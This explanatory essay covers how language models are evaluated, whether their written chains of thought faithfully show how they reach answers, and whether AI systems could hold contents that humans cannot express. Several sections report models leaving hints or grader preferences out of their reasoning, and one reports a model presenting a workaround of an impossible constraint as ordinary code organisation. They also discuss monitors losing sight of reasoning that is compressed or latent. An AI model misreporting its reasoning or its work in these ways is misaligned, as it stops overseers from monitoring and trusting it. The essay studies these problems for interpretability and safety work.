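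So far, the models seem to understand assertion. Zheng and colleagues then gave them two tasks. In one, a model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each of twelve situations. In the other, it read one of the sentences and rated how likely each situation was. If a model judges sentences by thinking about what speakers would say, the two sets of ratings should match.

The models' answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, the evidence shows that something is true but Robin still believes it is false, like someone who has read the safety reports on a glass walkway and cannot believe it will hold her. Most models ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when given that sentence, they treated the same situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning mode on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where the model had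 ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. Some models named Moore in nearly all of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences and do not work it out from what assertion requires.

The mismatch is real, but its importance is hard to judge without the same ratings from people. Many English speakers can hear that Moore's sentence is odd but would struggle to explain why, and their guesses about Robin might not match either. The test also concerns Robin's beliefs, so a model's score doesn't show whether the model itself asserts only what it believes.

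### Excusing a failure

A student who knows a subject may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how well a system's behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. They argue that when a language model succeeds, researchers look for signs that it cheated, but when it fails, they rarely ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused the failure. They call this an anthropocentric bias, and find a related one in people who deny that a model can really add because it doesn't add as we do.

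Sometimes a test requires an ability unrelated to the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways to test whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied": asking it which sentence was better, and checking which one it gave a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about grammar. People and models may also be tested under unequal conditions. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

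A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". DeepSeek's improvement with its reasoning mode on is similar. On Kim's account, the content effect is an example of a third problem, in which one process in the network interferes with another that would have given the right answer.

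Comparisons with people can also be unfair because we tend to measure other creatures against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this habit, which Buckner calls anthropofabulation. Experimenters may expect near-perfect scores from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. Correcting this does not always help the models, because if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists have assumed, we should excuse fewer human errors rather than more of the models' errors.

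Excuses of this kind can be used to defend any claim. Suppose someone insists that Fixture has perfectly mastered modus ponens, and blames each refusal to call off a match on the wording, the lack of time or some interfering process. If "ideal conditions" just means whatever conditions would produce the right answer, nothing Fixture does could count against the claim. We then can't detect the opposite error, anthropomorphism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reading human-like tendencies into a model too easily.

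Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model. They consider an excuse good if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts that explain the model's successes. This makes the excuse a factual claim, but some difficulty remains. They admit that researchers can find a circuit that contributes little to what the network does, and such a circuit would be poor evidence of competence.

Experimenters can also test an excuse for a model's failure without examining the network's internals, provided that whoever offers the excuse says in advance what would make the failure go away. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models were good at completing analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly without a tool such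 as a program they could run. This excuse is reasonable because someone can test it by giving a model the tool and seeing whether it solves the puzzles. The preference for yes or no that Hasan and colleagues found can be tested in the same way. An experimenter could measure how strongly a model favours "yes" in general, subtract that preference, and see whether what remains distinguishes valid inferences from invalid ones. If it doesn't, the preference was not hiding an ability to tell them apart.

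By this test, the reversal curse is a real lack of competence, since nothing suggests that an easier question would have revealed the missing fact. The lack is narrow because it affects facts the model has to recall, not facts given in the prompt.

Every excuse also assumes that we know which rule the model would follow without interference. Kripke's sceptic would ask why we should count the syllogism circuit as the model's real method and its knowledge of penguins as interference, when both contribute to its answers. The best reply is that, in several of these experiments, giving the model more time or a fairer question moves its answers towards a standard we already recognise. But in the experiment on Moore's paradox, reasoning mode made the mismatches more frequent, although they did not form a coherent alternative view of what people may assert. An excuse would be much harder to defend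 if a model's answers moved further from ours and became more consistent with one another the longer it reasoned.

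## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

DeepSeek V4 Flash followed a stated logic far better when it could write out its reasoning before answering. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, sets out premises and steps in ordinary language. If it is an accurate record, anyone who can read it can find out how the model reasons.

### Why the text looks like a record

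A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network runs the text so far through its layers once, in a forward pass. As Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), a single pass can do only a limited amount of work on a problem. The model therefore writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next pass.

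Suppose someone asks a model how many boxes of twelve she needs for 100 eggs. The model writes "100 ÷ 12 is 8, remainder 4, so eight boxes are not enough", and then "9". The remainder was part of the network's input when it produced "9". This text is therefore more plausibly a record of how the model reached its answer than Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1, which it wrote only after answering.

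In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives another reason to trust a model's written reasoning. He says the company rewards its models for the results of their reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it wrote that people could "read the mind" of the model if its chain of thought was "faithful and legible" (quoted in Willison, *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

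To infer a model's reasoning from its text this way, we have to assume that the text is legible, that its argument is valid (or at least good), and that it caused the answer. Any of these can be true without the others. The sentence about eggs is legible and its argument is valid, but perhaps the model would have answered 9 whatever it had written. Another model might write "96, short 4, vantage, 9", which few people could follow but which might be the calculation that produced the 9. A model could also write "100 ÷ 12 is 7, so 9 boxes", which is legible but a bad argument for the right answer.

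### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

One question in the study was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Normally, the model reasoned that it is plausible because Rooney is a footballer and shooting from outside the eighteen-yard box is part of football. When the researchers biased the model towards the other answer, it wrote that "outside the eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football, so the sentence was implausible.

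Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. NDTV reports that in those cases Claude mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures cover only answers that a hint changed, and the rest of the reasoning in those cases may have been accurate, so they don't measure how much of what Claude writes is false.

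A model's chain of thought can still leave out what influenced its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which researchers change something in a model's input, then ask a second model to judge from the chain of thought alone whether the change affected the answer. In one set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So a reader could sometimes learn more about what influenced Astra from its final answer than from its chain of thought.

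People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and none gave its position as a reason.

An influence on a model's answers can also disappear from its written reasoning during training. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, a Chinese article based on a podcast interview, describes joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Early in training, models wrote a lot about what their grader would prefer. Later they stopped writing about it, although their behaviour followed those preferences more closely. We can't tell from the text alone whether the models learned not to mention the grader or the step became automatic,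 as checking the mirror does for an experienced driver.

The models can still be interpreted despite these omissions. When a model follows the professor's hint, an ordinary inference explains its answer: an expert thinks the answer is (A), so it is probably (A). That inference is not deductively valid, but most people would accept it. An interpreter can discover it by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, even though the model has written a different argument. She then has to explain the chain of thought as further behaviour and cannot simply accept it as the reason for the answer.

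### Changing the text

An argument that leaves out an influence may still have helped cause the answer. In the Rooney example, the bias might have led the model to write about American football, and those words might then have led it to answer "implausible". Or the bias might have determined the answer directly, so the words made no difference. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by changing the words.

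In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them, and then had the model answer. These changes often altered the answer on some kinds of question but almost never did on others. The extent to which written reasoning causes a model's answers therefore varies by task, even for one model.

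OpenAI has a more striking example of text that made no difference. It asked three models to name the official who had been called the "masked man on the white horse", and told them not to reason about the question in their chains of thought. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the odd instruction and then named William Clark, an official in the Reagan administration. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, with no reasoning about the question, and still got the answer right.

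This question tested memory, so a model could answer it in a single pass, and it came with an unusual instruction. Models' ability to control their written reasoning is fairly new. OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* in March 2026. By September, Astra could follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of such chains, and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The better a model is at writing the reasoning someone requests, the less an interpreter can learn from the fact that it wrote a particular argument.

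Written reasoning can still be very informative when it is incomplete. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading models' chains of thought can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking only at what the models do and say.

### Wrong steps and right answers

A model can also reach the right answer through a bad argument. When Barman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B add numbers by a stated procedure, it executed the procedure incorrectly for most of the answers it got right. Someone checking only the answers would have thought the model was following the procedure.

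Kaya Stechly and colleagues studied this more systematically in 2025 by training networks to find paths through mazes and to write out the steps of a search algorithm called A* before giving the path. A* keeps a list of squares to explore, estimates how far each is from the goal and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Because every step follows exact rules, a program can check whether the written steps are valid and whether the path works.

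Networks trained on correct steps did much better than networks trained only to give the path, but they often wrote an invalid series of steps before a correct path. Stechly and colleagues also trained networks on steps from a different maze than the path that followed. These networks did about as well as the ones trained on correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

Steps for the wrong maze cannot justify a path through the right one, so whatever the irrelevant steps contributed, it was not the information a reader would find in them. A model's improvement with written steps therefore does not prove that it uses the steps as reasons. This does not show that the networks trained on correct steps ignored them, since two networks can learn to use their text differently. The networks were also small and trained only on mazes. A large language model has learned from an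 enormous amount of human writing in which "so" and "therefore" usually connect claims, and it may use those words in much the same way in its own reasoning.

Text can help a model even when it has no meaning. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in 2024 that a small transformer could use a row of dots in place of a chain of thought. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With the dots, the transformer solved problems that it could not solve when it had to answer immediately. Each dot gives the transformer another position at which to compute, so it can test many combinations in parallel. It needed special training to learn this, and when Lanham and colleagues gave an ordinary language model dots instead of reasoning, its answers did not improve.

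A row of dots cannot be judged valid or invalid as an argument. If the network reasoned while processing the dots, its premises and steps are in its activations, and an interpreter has to look for them there with methods like those Nanda used to study how a network does modular addition.

A valid chain of thought is useful whatever caused the answer. A mathematician can check a model's proof without knowing how the model found it, just as she can with a colleague's proof. If the proof is valid, she has a good reason to accept its conclusion. But she can infer from the proof which rules the model follows only if the model would have rejected the conclusion, or at least hesitated, had the proof failed.

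### Odd words

Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, has read many unedited chains of thought from OpenAI's models. During training, some words became far more common in them than in ordinary English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". According to Techno 之王, Schoen estimates that these words mean roughly what they do in English about a third of the time, and that otherwise their meaning is too vague to determine. In one case, a model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then continued with it.

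According to Schoen, a model's reasoning can depart from standard English because nothing in training requires the model to use it. This is the drawback of the policy Pachocki describes, in which developers do not grade the chain of thought. The model then has no incentive to hide its reasoning, but also none to keep it readable.

The word "craft" is easier to interpret than the others. Models often wrote it when they were about to turn from reasoning to composing the reply, as in "let's craft message to final". A reader could work out its function from the circumstances in which it appears, as Davidson's interpreter does with "Es regnet". The same method might work for "vantage". We could reasonably translate it as "try another way" if it always came just before the model tried a different approach, and the model carried on with the old approach when researchers deleted the word. If it appeared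 in no particular circumstances and deleting it changed nothing, we would have no reason to think it meant anything.

Arun Jose measured legibility more broadly in 2025, with 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then switched to a readable final answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it reach correct answers. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more or less successful than the others. The illegible text may therefore be a mix of useful shorthand and harmless clutter.

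The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose results OpenAI published with its own, found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and more often contained phrases with no clear meaning, but was still generally understandable. AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to a reader who knew the context. In Eadicicco's *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?* (2026), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares this kind of language to human shorthand. A doctor's notes, for example, can contain ordinary medical reasoning even if her patients can't read them.

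Readable reasoning can also give a reader the wrong idea of what the model is doing. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to write code under constraints that made the task impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as a normal way of dividing up the code.

Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, which another model may have written. Techno 之王 mentions a study in which the summaries systematically made the original reasoning sound more pleasant. For example, a complaint that a task was annoying became excitement about a challenge. Someone who wants to know how a model reasons should therefore first find out whether the text is the model's original reasoning or a summary.

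### Reasoning without writing

A written token carries very little of what the model computed to choose it. A token chosen from 200,000 possibilities can carry at most about 18 bits of information, while the activations behind that choice may consist of thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model passes such activations to its next stage of computation without first turning them into words.

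One way to do this is to feed the activations from the last layer back into the first, where the next word would normally go. Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a small language model to do so in 2024. They tested it on questions that required following chains of invented classes to work out which of two classes something belonged to. They found that a single internal state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought normally has to follow one step at a time. Such a model might reach the same conclusion as a person, but a sequence of inferences would be a poor description of how it got there.

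Another way is to repeat some of the layers before the model writes anything. Engineers call this recurrent depth, and they call a network that does it a looped transformer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network whose third layer leads back to the second. If the data go through these two layers three times, the full order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the network does eight layers of processing with four layers of weights. The experimental model that changed its answer from "jars" to "glow sticks" after more repetitions worked in a similar way.

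A short loop of this kind is no harder to describe than an ordinary network with eight layers. Description gets harder when a network can keep looping, or feeding its activations back, until it has solved the whole problem. An interpreter would then have no written steps to read, though she could still study the activations. The lack of text doesn't make the reasoning alien, just as a chess player's reasoning doesn't become alien when she stops thinking aloud. Whether the activations might represent something that no words could express is a further question.

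### What Astra does

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim, its source was an unnamed person who knew about the model's development. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) repeated the claim and added that some of Astra's reasoning was therefore not in natural language. Several specialists he consulted were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and take it further.

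OpenAI's Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting "confused" but, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out, did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. If his figure is right, a forward pass in Astra is at most twice as deep as one in GPT-4, a 2023 model, so Astra must still write down intermediate results when a problem needs many more steps than that.

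OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than Sol's. Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappeared when researchers compared longer chains.

Astra can also solve much longer problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested this with competition mathematics problems that had to be answered immediately. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take about 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the 31-minute estimate too high.

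If the figure is roughly right, Astra internally takes steps that most people would need to write down. Its answers are right by ordinary mathematical standards, so nothing here suggests that it uses different rules of inference. But an interpreter has no indication of how Astra reached them. It might carry out the steps of a normal solution, use a shortcut that only works for competition problems, or combine many weak clues as other models do in arithmetic.

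It is less clear how far the architecture is responsible. Pachocki wrote on X that reading chains of thought might become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". His essay a few days later gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly reason while they are communicating with people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of that communication.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
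- Better training on text has made them more capable without any written reasoning.

OpenAI also said that it was "quite confident" that the architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over what it writes.

In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought, as does making it better at predicting text. This is consistent with the earlier claim about control, because controlling a chain of thought and reasoning without one are different abilities. But it fits less well with the suggestion that architecture is irrelevant. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

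### When a model has to write

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. They point out that within a transformer's forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when it passes to later positions in the text. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token.

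Suppose a network has 100 layers and a problem needs 1,000 steps, each of which takes one layer and depends on the step before. The network then needs at least ten passes, with written tokens in between. This applies to a treasure hunt in which every clue leads to the next, but not to checking 1,000 boxes for a coin, because a network can check many boxes at the same time. Dots can help with this second kind of problem by giving the network more room to work in parallel, but a dot cannot carry a result from one pass to the next if it is the same whatever the network has computed.

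The argument also applies to the hint experiments. Following a professor's hint is easy enough to do in a single pass, so a model doesn't need to write about it. In 2025, the nonprofit research group METR tested this by replacing simple hints with clues too complicated for the models to use without written reasoning. The models then almost always wrote out how they were using the clue. Astra fits the same pattern so far. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text about something else.

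A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy on hard problems, where the model could not have reached its answer without it. It is less trustworthy on easy questions, including many of the simple logic puzzles that experimenters use to test deductive norms. A model can accept a modus ponens inference in one pass, before writing any reasoning, and then write whatever justification usually accompanies it.

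But ten passes need only a few tokens between them, and the argument doesn't guarantee that those tokens are in English or mention everything that affected the answer. The boundary between easy and hard also moves, as it apparently did between Sol and Astra. The argument also depends on text being the only way back to the bottom of the network, so it fails completely for a model that feeds its activations back without limit.

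According to a report on the November study in the Russian business publication Инк, OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to follow but needs more computation to produce the same answer. Developers who want written steps can therefore often get them if they pay for the extra tokens.

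## Could a system reason with contents that humans cannot express?

A network that reasons in its activations does not have to put what it represents into words, so some of its states might have alien content, meaning content that human languages cannot express. If the premises and conclusions of its inferences had such content, nobody could write the inferences down, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them.

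### From strange inferences to strange meanings

One argument for alien content relies on an inferential-role theory of meaning, which holds that the meaning of a word or an internal state depends on the inferences it takes part in. For example, someone means what we mean by "and" if she infers both A and B from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from A and B together. If this theory is right, a system that makes unfamiliar inferences has states with unfamiliar meanings. Harbour, which applies modus ponens only to light containers, would mean something by "if" that no English word means.

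In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) apply a theory of this kind to language models. The theory comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who bases meaning on the norms a community of speakers applies to inferences. Arai and Tsugawa reject the main rival theory, on which the meaning of a sentence is its truth conditions, or how the world has to be for the sentence to be true. They argue that a language model's only standard of truth is its training data, so on the rival theory its sentences would mean nothing, a result they find counterintuitive. Many sceptics would accept this result, so the argument will persuade only readers who already think a model's sentences mean something.

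The theory also risks giving one word too many meanings. McGee and his critics make different inferences with "if", but they seem to disagree about a shared meaning rather than use the word in two senses. Brandom's appeal to norms helps here, because they belong to the same community and accept correction from each other. The same appeal would help with Harbour if its operators corrected it and it responded to the correction.

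Externalist theories weaken the argument further, because they tie meaning to causes or history. On Saul Kripke's account of names, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because our use of the name traces back to him through a chain of earlier uses. A student who thinks Aristotle was a Roman general will make odd inferences, but they are still about Aristotle. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use this tradition to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts.

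Externalism is most convincing for words that refer to something in the world, such as "Aristotle" and "water", and "if" does not refer to anything in that way. But the way a speaker learned a word may help determine its meaning even when the word is a logical one. Williamson's speakers have odd theories about vixens, yet they plausibly mean what their neighbours mean because they learned the words from those neighbours. A language model that learned "if" from human writing might inherit its meaning in a similar way. A pattern of activations that arose in training and that no human ever named inherits no meaning from human use, so alien content is more likely in such patterns than in the model's English.

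### Odd categories, odd grammar and no truth

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else. The system finds a crucial factor and identifies some examples of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may share a disease that nobody has named, or they may share something that fits none of our categories, so that we cannot even tell what sort of thing to look for.

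In Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages*, this example belongs with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Eklund accepts that a language could have simple words for categories like this, perhaps so odd that we could never learn them. He does not call such a language alien, because its words are still ordinary predicates that apply to some things and not to others.

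Grue is easy to express, but other categories are harder. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to choose a group from 300 objects, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and most of these groups have no description much shorter than a list of their members. A network might use a category like that. Its weights and the instructions for running it would still specify exactly which inputs it puts in the category, so a long enough document could describe how it sorts things. But nobody could think with that document, and it would record the network's mistakes along with everything else. Saying that humans cannot express a category therefore has to mean that they cannot express it in a form they can use.

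Eklund is more interested in languages with a different structure. An ordinary simple sentence joins a name to a predicate, as in "Socrates is wise". Suppose a weather station reports on rain, wind and frost with strings of three symbols, each @ or #, and its designers matched the eight possible strings to the eight possible combinations of weather at random. Changing the first symbol may then change what the string reports about all three, so no symbol stands for rain or for anything else we have a word for. Agustín Rayo has described a more general language in which strings of symbols correspond to sets of possible worlds, and Eklund compares its structure to that of coordinates.

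We can still translate every report from the weather station as a whole, for example as "rain and wind but no frost", so a strange grammar doesn't imply that the content is inexpressible. The grammar may also be less strange than it looks. Eklund considers a language whose sentences consist only of names, such as "Socrates Plato", or only of predicates, such as "mortal senile wise". By convention, two names together could mean that their bearers are identical, and a row of predicates could mean that something has all those properties. Both sentences would then have ordinary meanings.

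Eklund's third case is a language without truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's outputs might express constraints on probabilities, whatever their English words seem to mean. One output might require rain to be at least twice as probable as snow. Because this is a requirement and not a description, it is neither true nor false, but English can still express it. Eklund doesn't find such cases very strange, since some philosophers think moral sentences express attitudes and have no truth conditions. He would find it stranger if a language described the world by some standard other than truth. He mentions philosophers who explained a sentence's meaning by what would prove it rather than what would make it true, much as Ledger's logic does for mathematics.

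The usual definition of validity does not apply to sentences that cannot be true or false, but a similar standard may. If rain must be at least twice as probable as snow, and snow at least twice as probable as hail, then rain must be at least four times as probable as hail. Every set of probabilities that meets the first two constraints also meets the third. We could check a system's inferences by this standard without supposing that its states are true.

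Eklund believes languages with alien structures are possible, mainly because he sees no good argument against them. He also speculates that today's AI systems might already use one. Some linguists think people learn language with an innate faculty specific to it. Neural networks learn with general methods, so their sentences might look like English without having its structure. Eklund admits this idea faces many problems. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues found that the models they studied represent words together with their grammatical roles, which also counts against the idea for those models.

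### What makes a state mean anything

Cappelen and Dever use the term "metasemantics" for an account of why words or states mean what they do. Kripke's chain of uses is part of the metasemantics of human names. If a system had an alien metasemantics, its states would get their meanings in a way that ours do not. Cappelen and Dever's example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that OpenAI trained partly on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps the way Common Crawl extracts text from those pages helps to determine what "snow is white" means when GPT-3 produces it. The sentence might still mean that snow is white. Whether a system's contents are alien is a separate question from whether it acquired them in an alien way.

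This freedom needs a limit. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. A friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions. Alex replies that those matter only for people, and that what a rock means is determined by the positions of its quartz crystals. But he has given no reason to think that the crystals have anything to do with meaning.

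Cappelen and Dever look for such a reason one level up, in what they call meta-metasemantics, where we can ask why a chain of uses, rather than the descriptions people associate with a name, should fix what the name refers to. One answer is that people use names to pass on information about distant things they know little about, and a chain of uses suits that purpose better. They apply the same idea to an imaginary system that guides the world economy and whose outputs supposedly mean probability distributions over strategies in games. These distributions count as contents if they help us assess how well the system guides the economy and how well it organises itself to do so. If humans and a machine share nothing at this level, Cappelen and Dever recommend going up another, and they see no limit to how many levels we might need.

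Eklund objects to this hierarchy. Metasemantic facts are supposed to determine what words mean. If further facts determine those facts, and so on forever, meaning depends on an endless chain, which many philosophers think is impossible. He proposes a single general theory of what determines meaning in any language, which would not have to be on a higher level than theories about people or about machines. Those theories would be special cases of it, as the rule for objects falling near the Earth is a special case of a general law of gravity.

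Eklund also disputes their claim that externalism just happens to be true of human languages. They argue that it depends on habits we might not have had, such as deferring to experts. Eklund replies that anything with meaning may need some connection to the outside world, even if the details vary. If he is right, a system's history always matters to what its states mean, however odd its inferences are.

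Eklund's version avoids the regress and keeps the most useful part of Cappelen and Dever's proposal, the requirement that contents help explain or assess a system. Alex's quartz crystals don't meet that requirement. But nobody has the general theory yet, and in the example about the economy, the standard for assessing the system comes from its design. The example therefore gives little guidance about a state that arose in training and that nobody chose a purpose for.

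### Davidson on languages we could not translate

Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. People who believe in radically different ways of thinking usually say that each way organises the world or fits the evidence. Davidson replied that organising requires separate things to organise, so a language that organises the world must pick out objects and properties much as ours does. He also argued that fitting all the evidence just means being true, so the supposed alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

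Davidson doubted that anyone could understand this combination. We best understand truth in a language through T-sentences, such as the statement that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. To write one, we have to translate the foreign sentence into our own language. If we can't translate anything, we have no idea what would make the sentences true, and no reason to call the sounds a language.

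Davidson's argument is strong as a claim about evidence. An observer who could interpret nothing in a network's activations would have no grounds for saying that they represented anything rather than merely caused outputs. The argument is weaker as a claim about what can exist. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They have a language but could not understand some of the physics that other people know. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding, he would be wrong. Humans may be in the same position relative to some possible machine.

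Nagel's example involves only a partial failure, since the nine-year-olds could translate most of what other adults say. Davidson also discussed partial failures. Suppose your companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "handsome yawl", a yawl being a similar kind of boat. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. An interpreter has to assume broad agreement before she can identify any difference, and Davidson thought that nothing would then determine whether a remaining difference was in concepts or in beliefs.

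This doesn't rule out a concept that humans lack. Imagine that we can translate everything the data-mining system produces except one label, which we call "gloobish", a word borrowed from Cappelen and Dever. The system applies the label to the patients, the birds and the high-pressure area. An interpreter could insist that "gloobish" means "unhealthy" and that the system has a false belief about the weather. But if she has to attribute another false belief for every new example, while the label keeps predicting deaths, she would do better to conclude that she has no word for what the label means. Some borderline cases may have no right answer, as Davidson thought, but it doesn't follow that every case is borderline.

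Cappelen and Dever also reply that Davidson-style interpretation requires beliefs and desires, and that AI systems may have contents without either. This reply is now harder for them to apply to language models, since they conclude in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT has both beliefs and desires.

Davidson's best answer is that once we learn what "gloobish" means, we can add it to English, so the translation succeeds. He would be right about any content that people can learn. Whether alien content is possible therefore depends less on our present vocabulary than on which new words humans could learn.

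### Recording a content without a word for it

Chalmers's proposed thought logging system would list a network's attitudes as they occur, but a log in English would have gaps if some of their contents could not be expressed in English. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and need new words for them, which should be general enough to reuse but detailed enough to be informative. They created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that a person can use an invented word to communicate with a model. But people already understood length and variety, so neither word taught them a concept that only the machine had.

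We can easily introduce a new symbol, but it may convey nothing. Cappelen and Dever point out that we could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system detects when its red light flashes". We could then use the word correctly without knowing any more about the feature. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself. Our deference to the system would only explain how the word got that meaning. They are unsure this is possible, because deferring to someone may involve respecting what she knows, and a machine may not know anything in that sense.

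They also describe a less demanding method, which they call bridging, where we find a human content that is usefully related to the system's content. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two differ in content, but someone who hears "ouch" as a report will usually understand the speaker well enough. Similarly, a verbal description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows. Translating the odd word "vantage" in a chain of thought as "try another way" would be a bridge of this kind, even if the model's state had further content.

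A translation of a system's reasoning is useful only if it preserves which conclusions follow from which premises. Suppose we translate a system's word "gloobish" as "unhealthy", and the system infers from seeing a gloobish flock that deaths will rise in coastal towns. Our translation makes that look like a bad inference. A notation that recorded the rules for when the system applies the word and what it infers from it would be more informative. On an inferential-role theory of meaning, someone who mastered those rules would understand the word.

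### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. An interpreter can therefore start from many shared concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

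AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which a version of AlphaZero and a slightly stronger one chose different moves, so that any concepts they found would probably be ones the program had learned late in training. They then compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones its search had explored.

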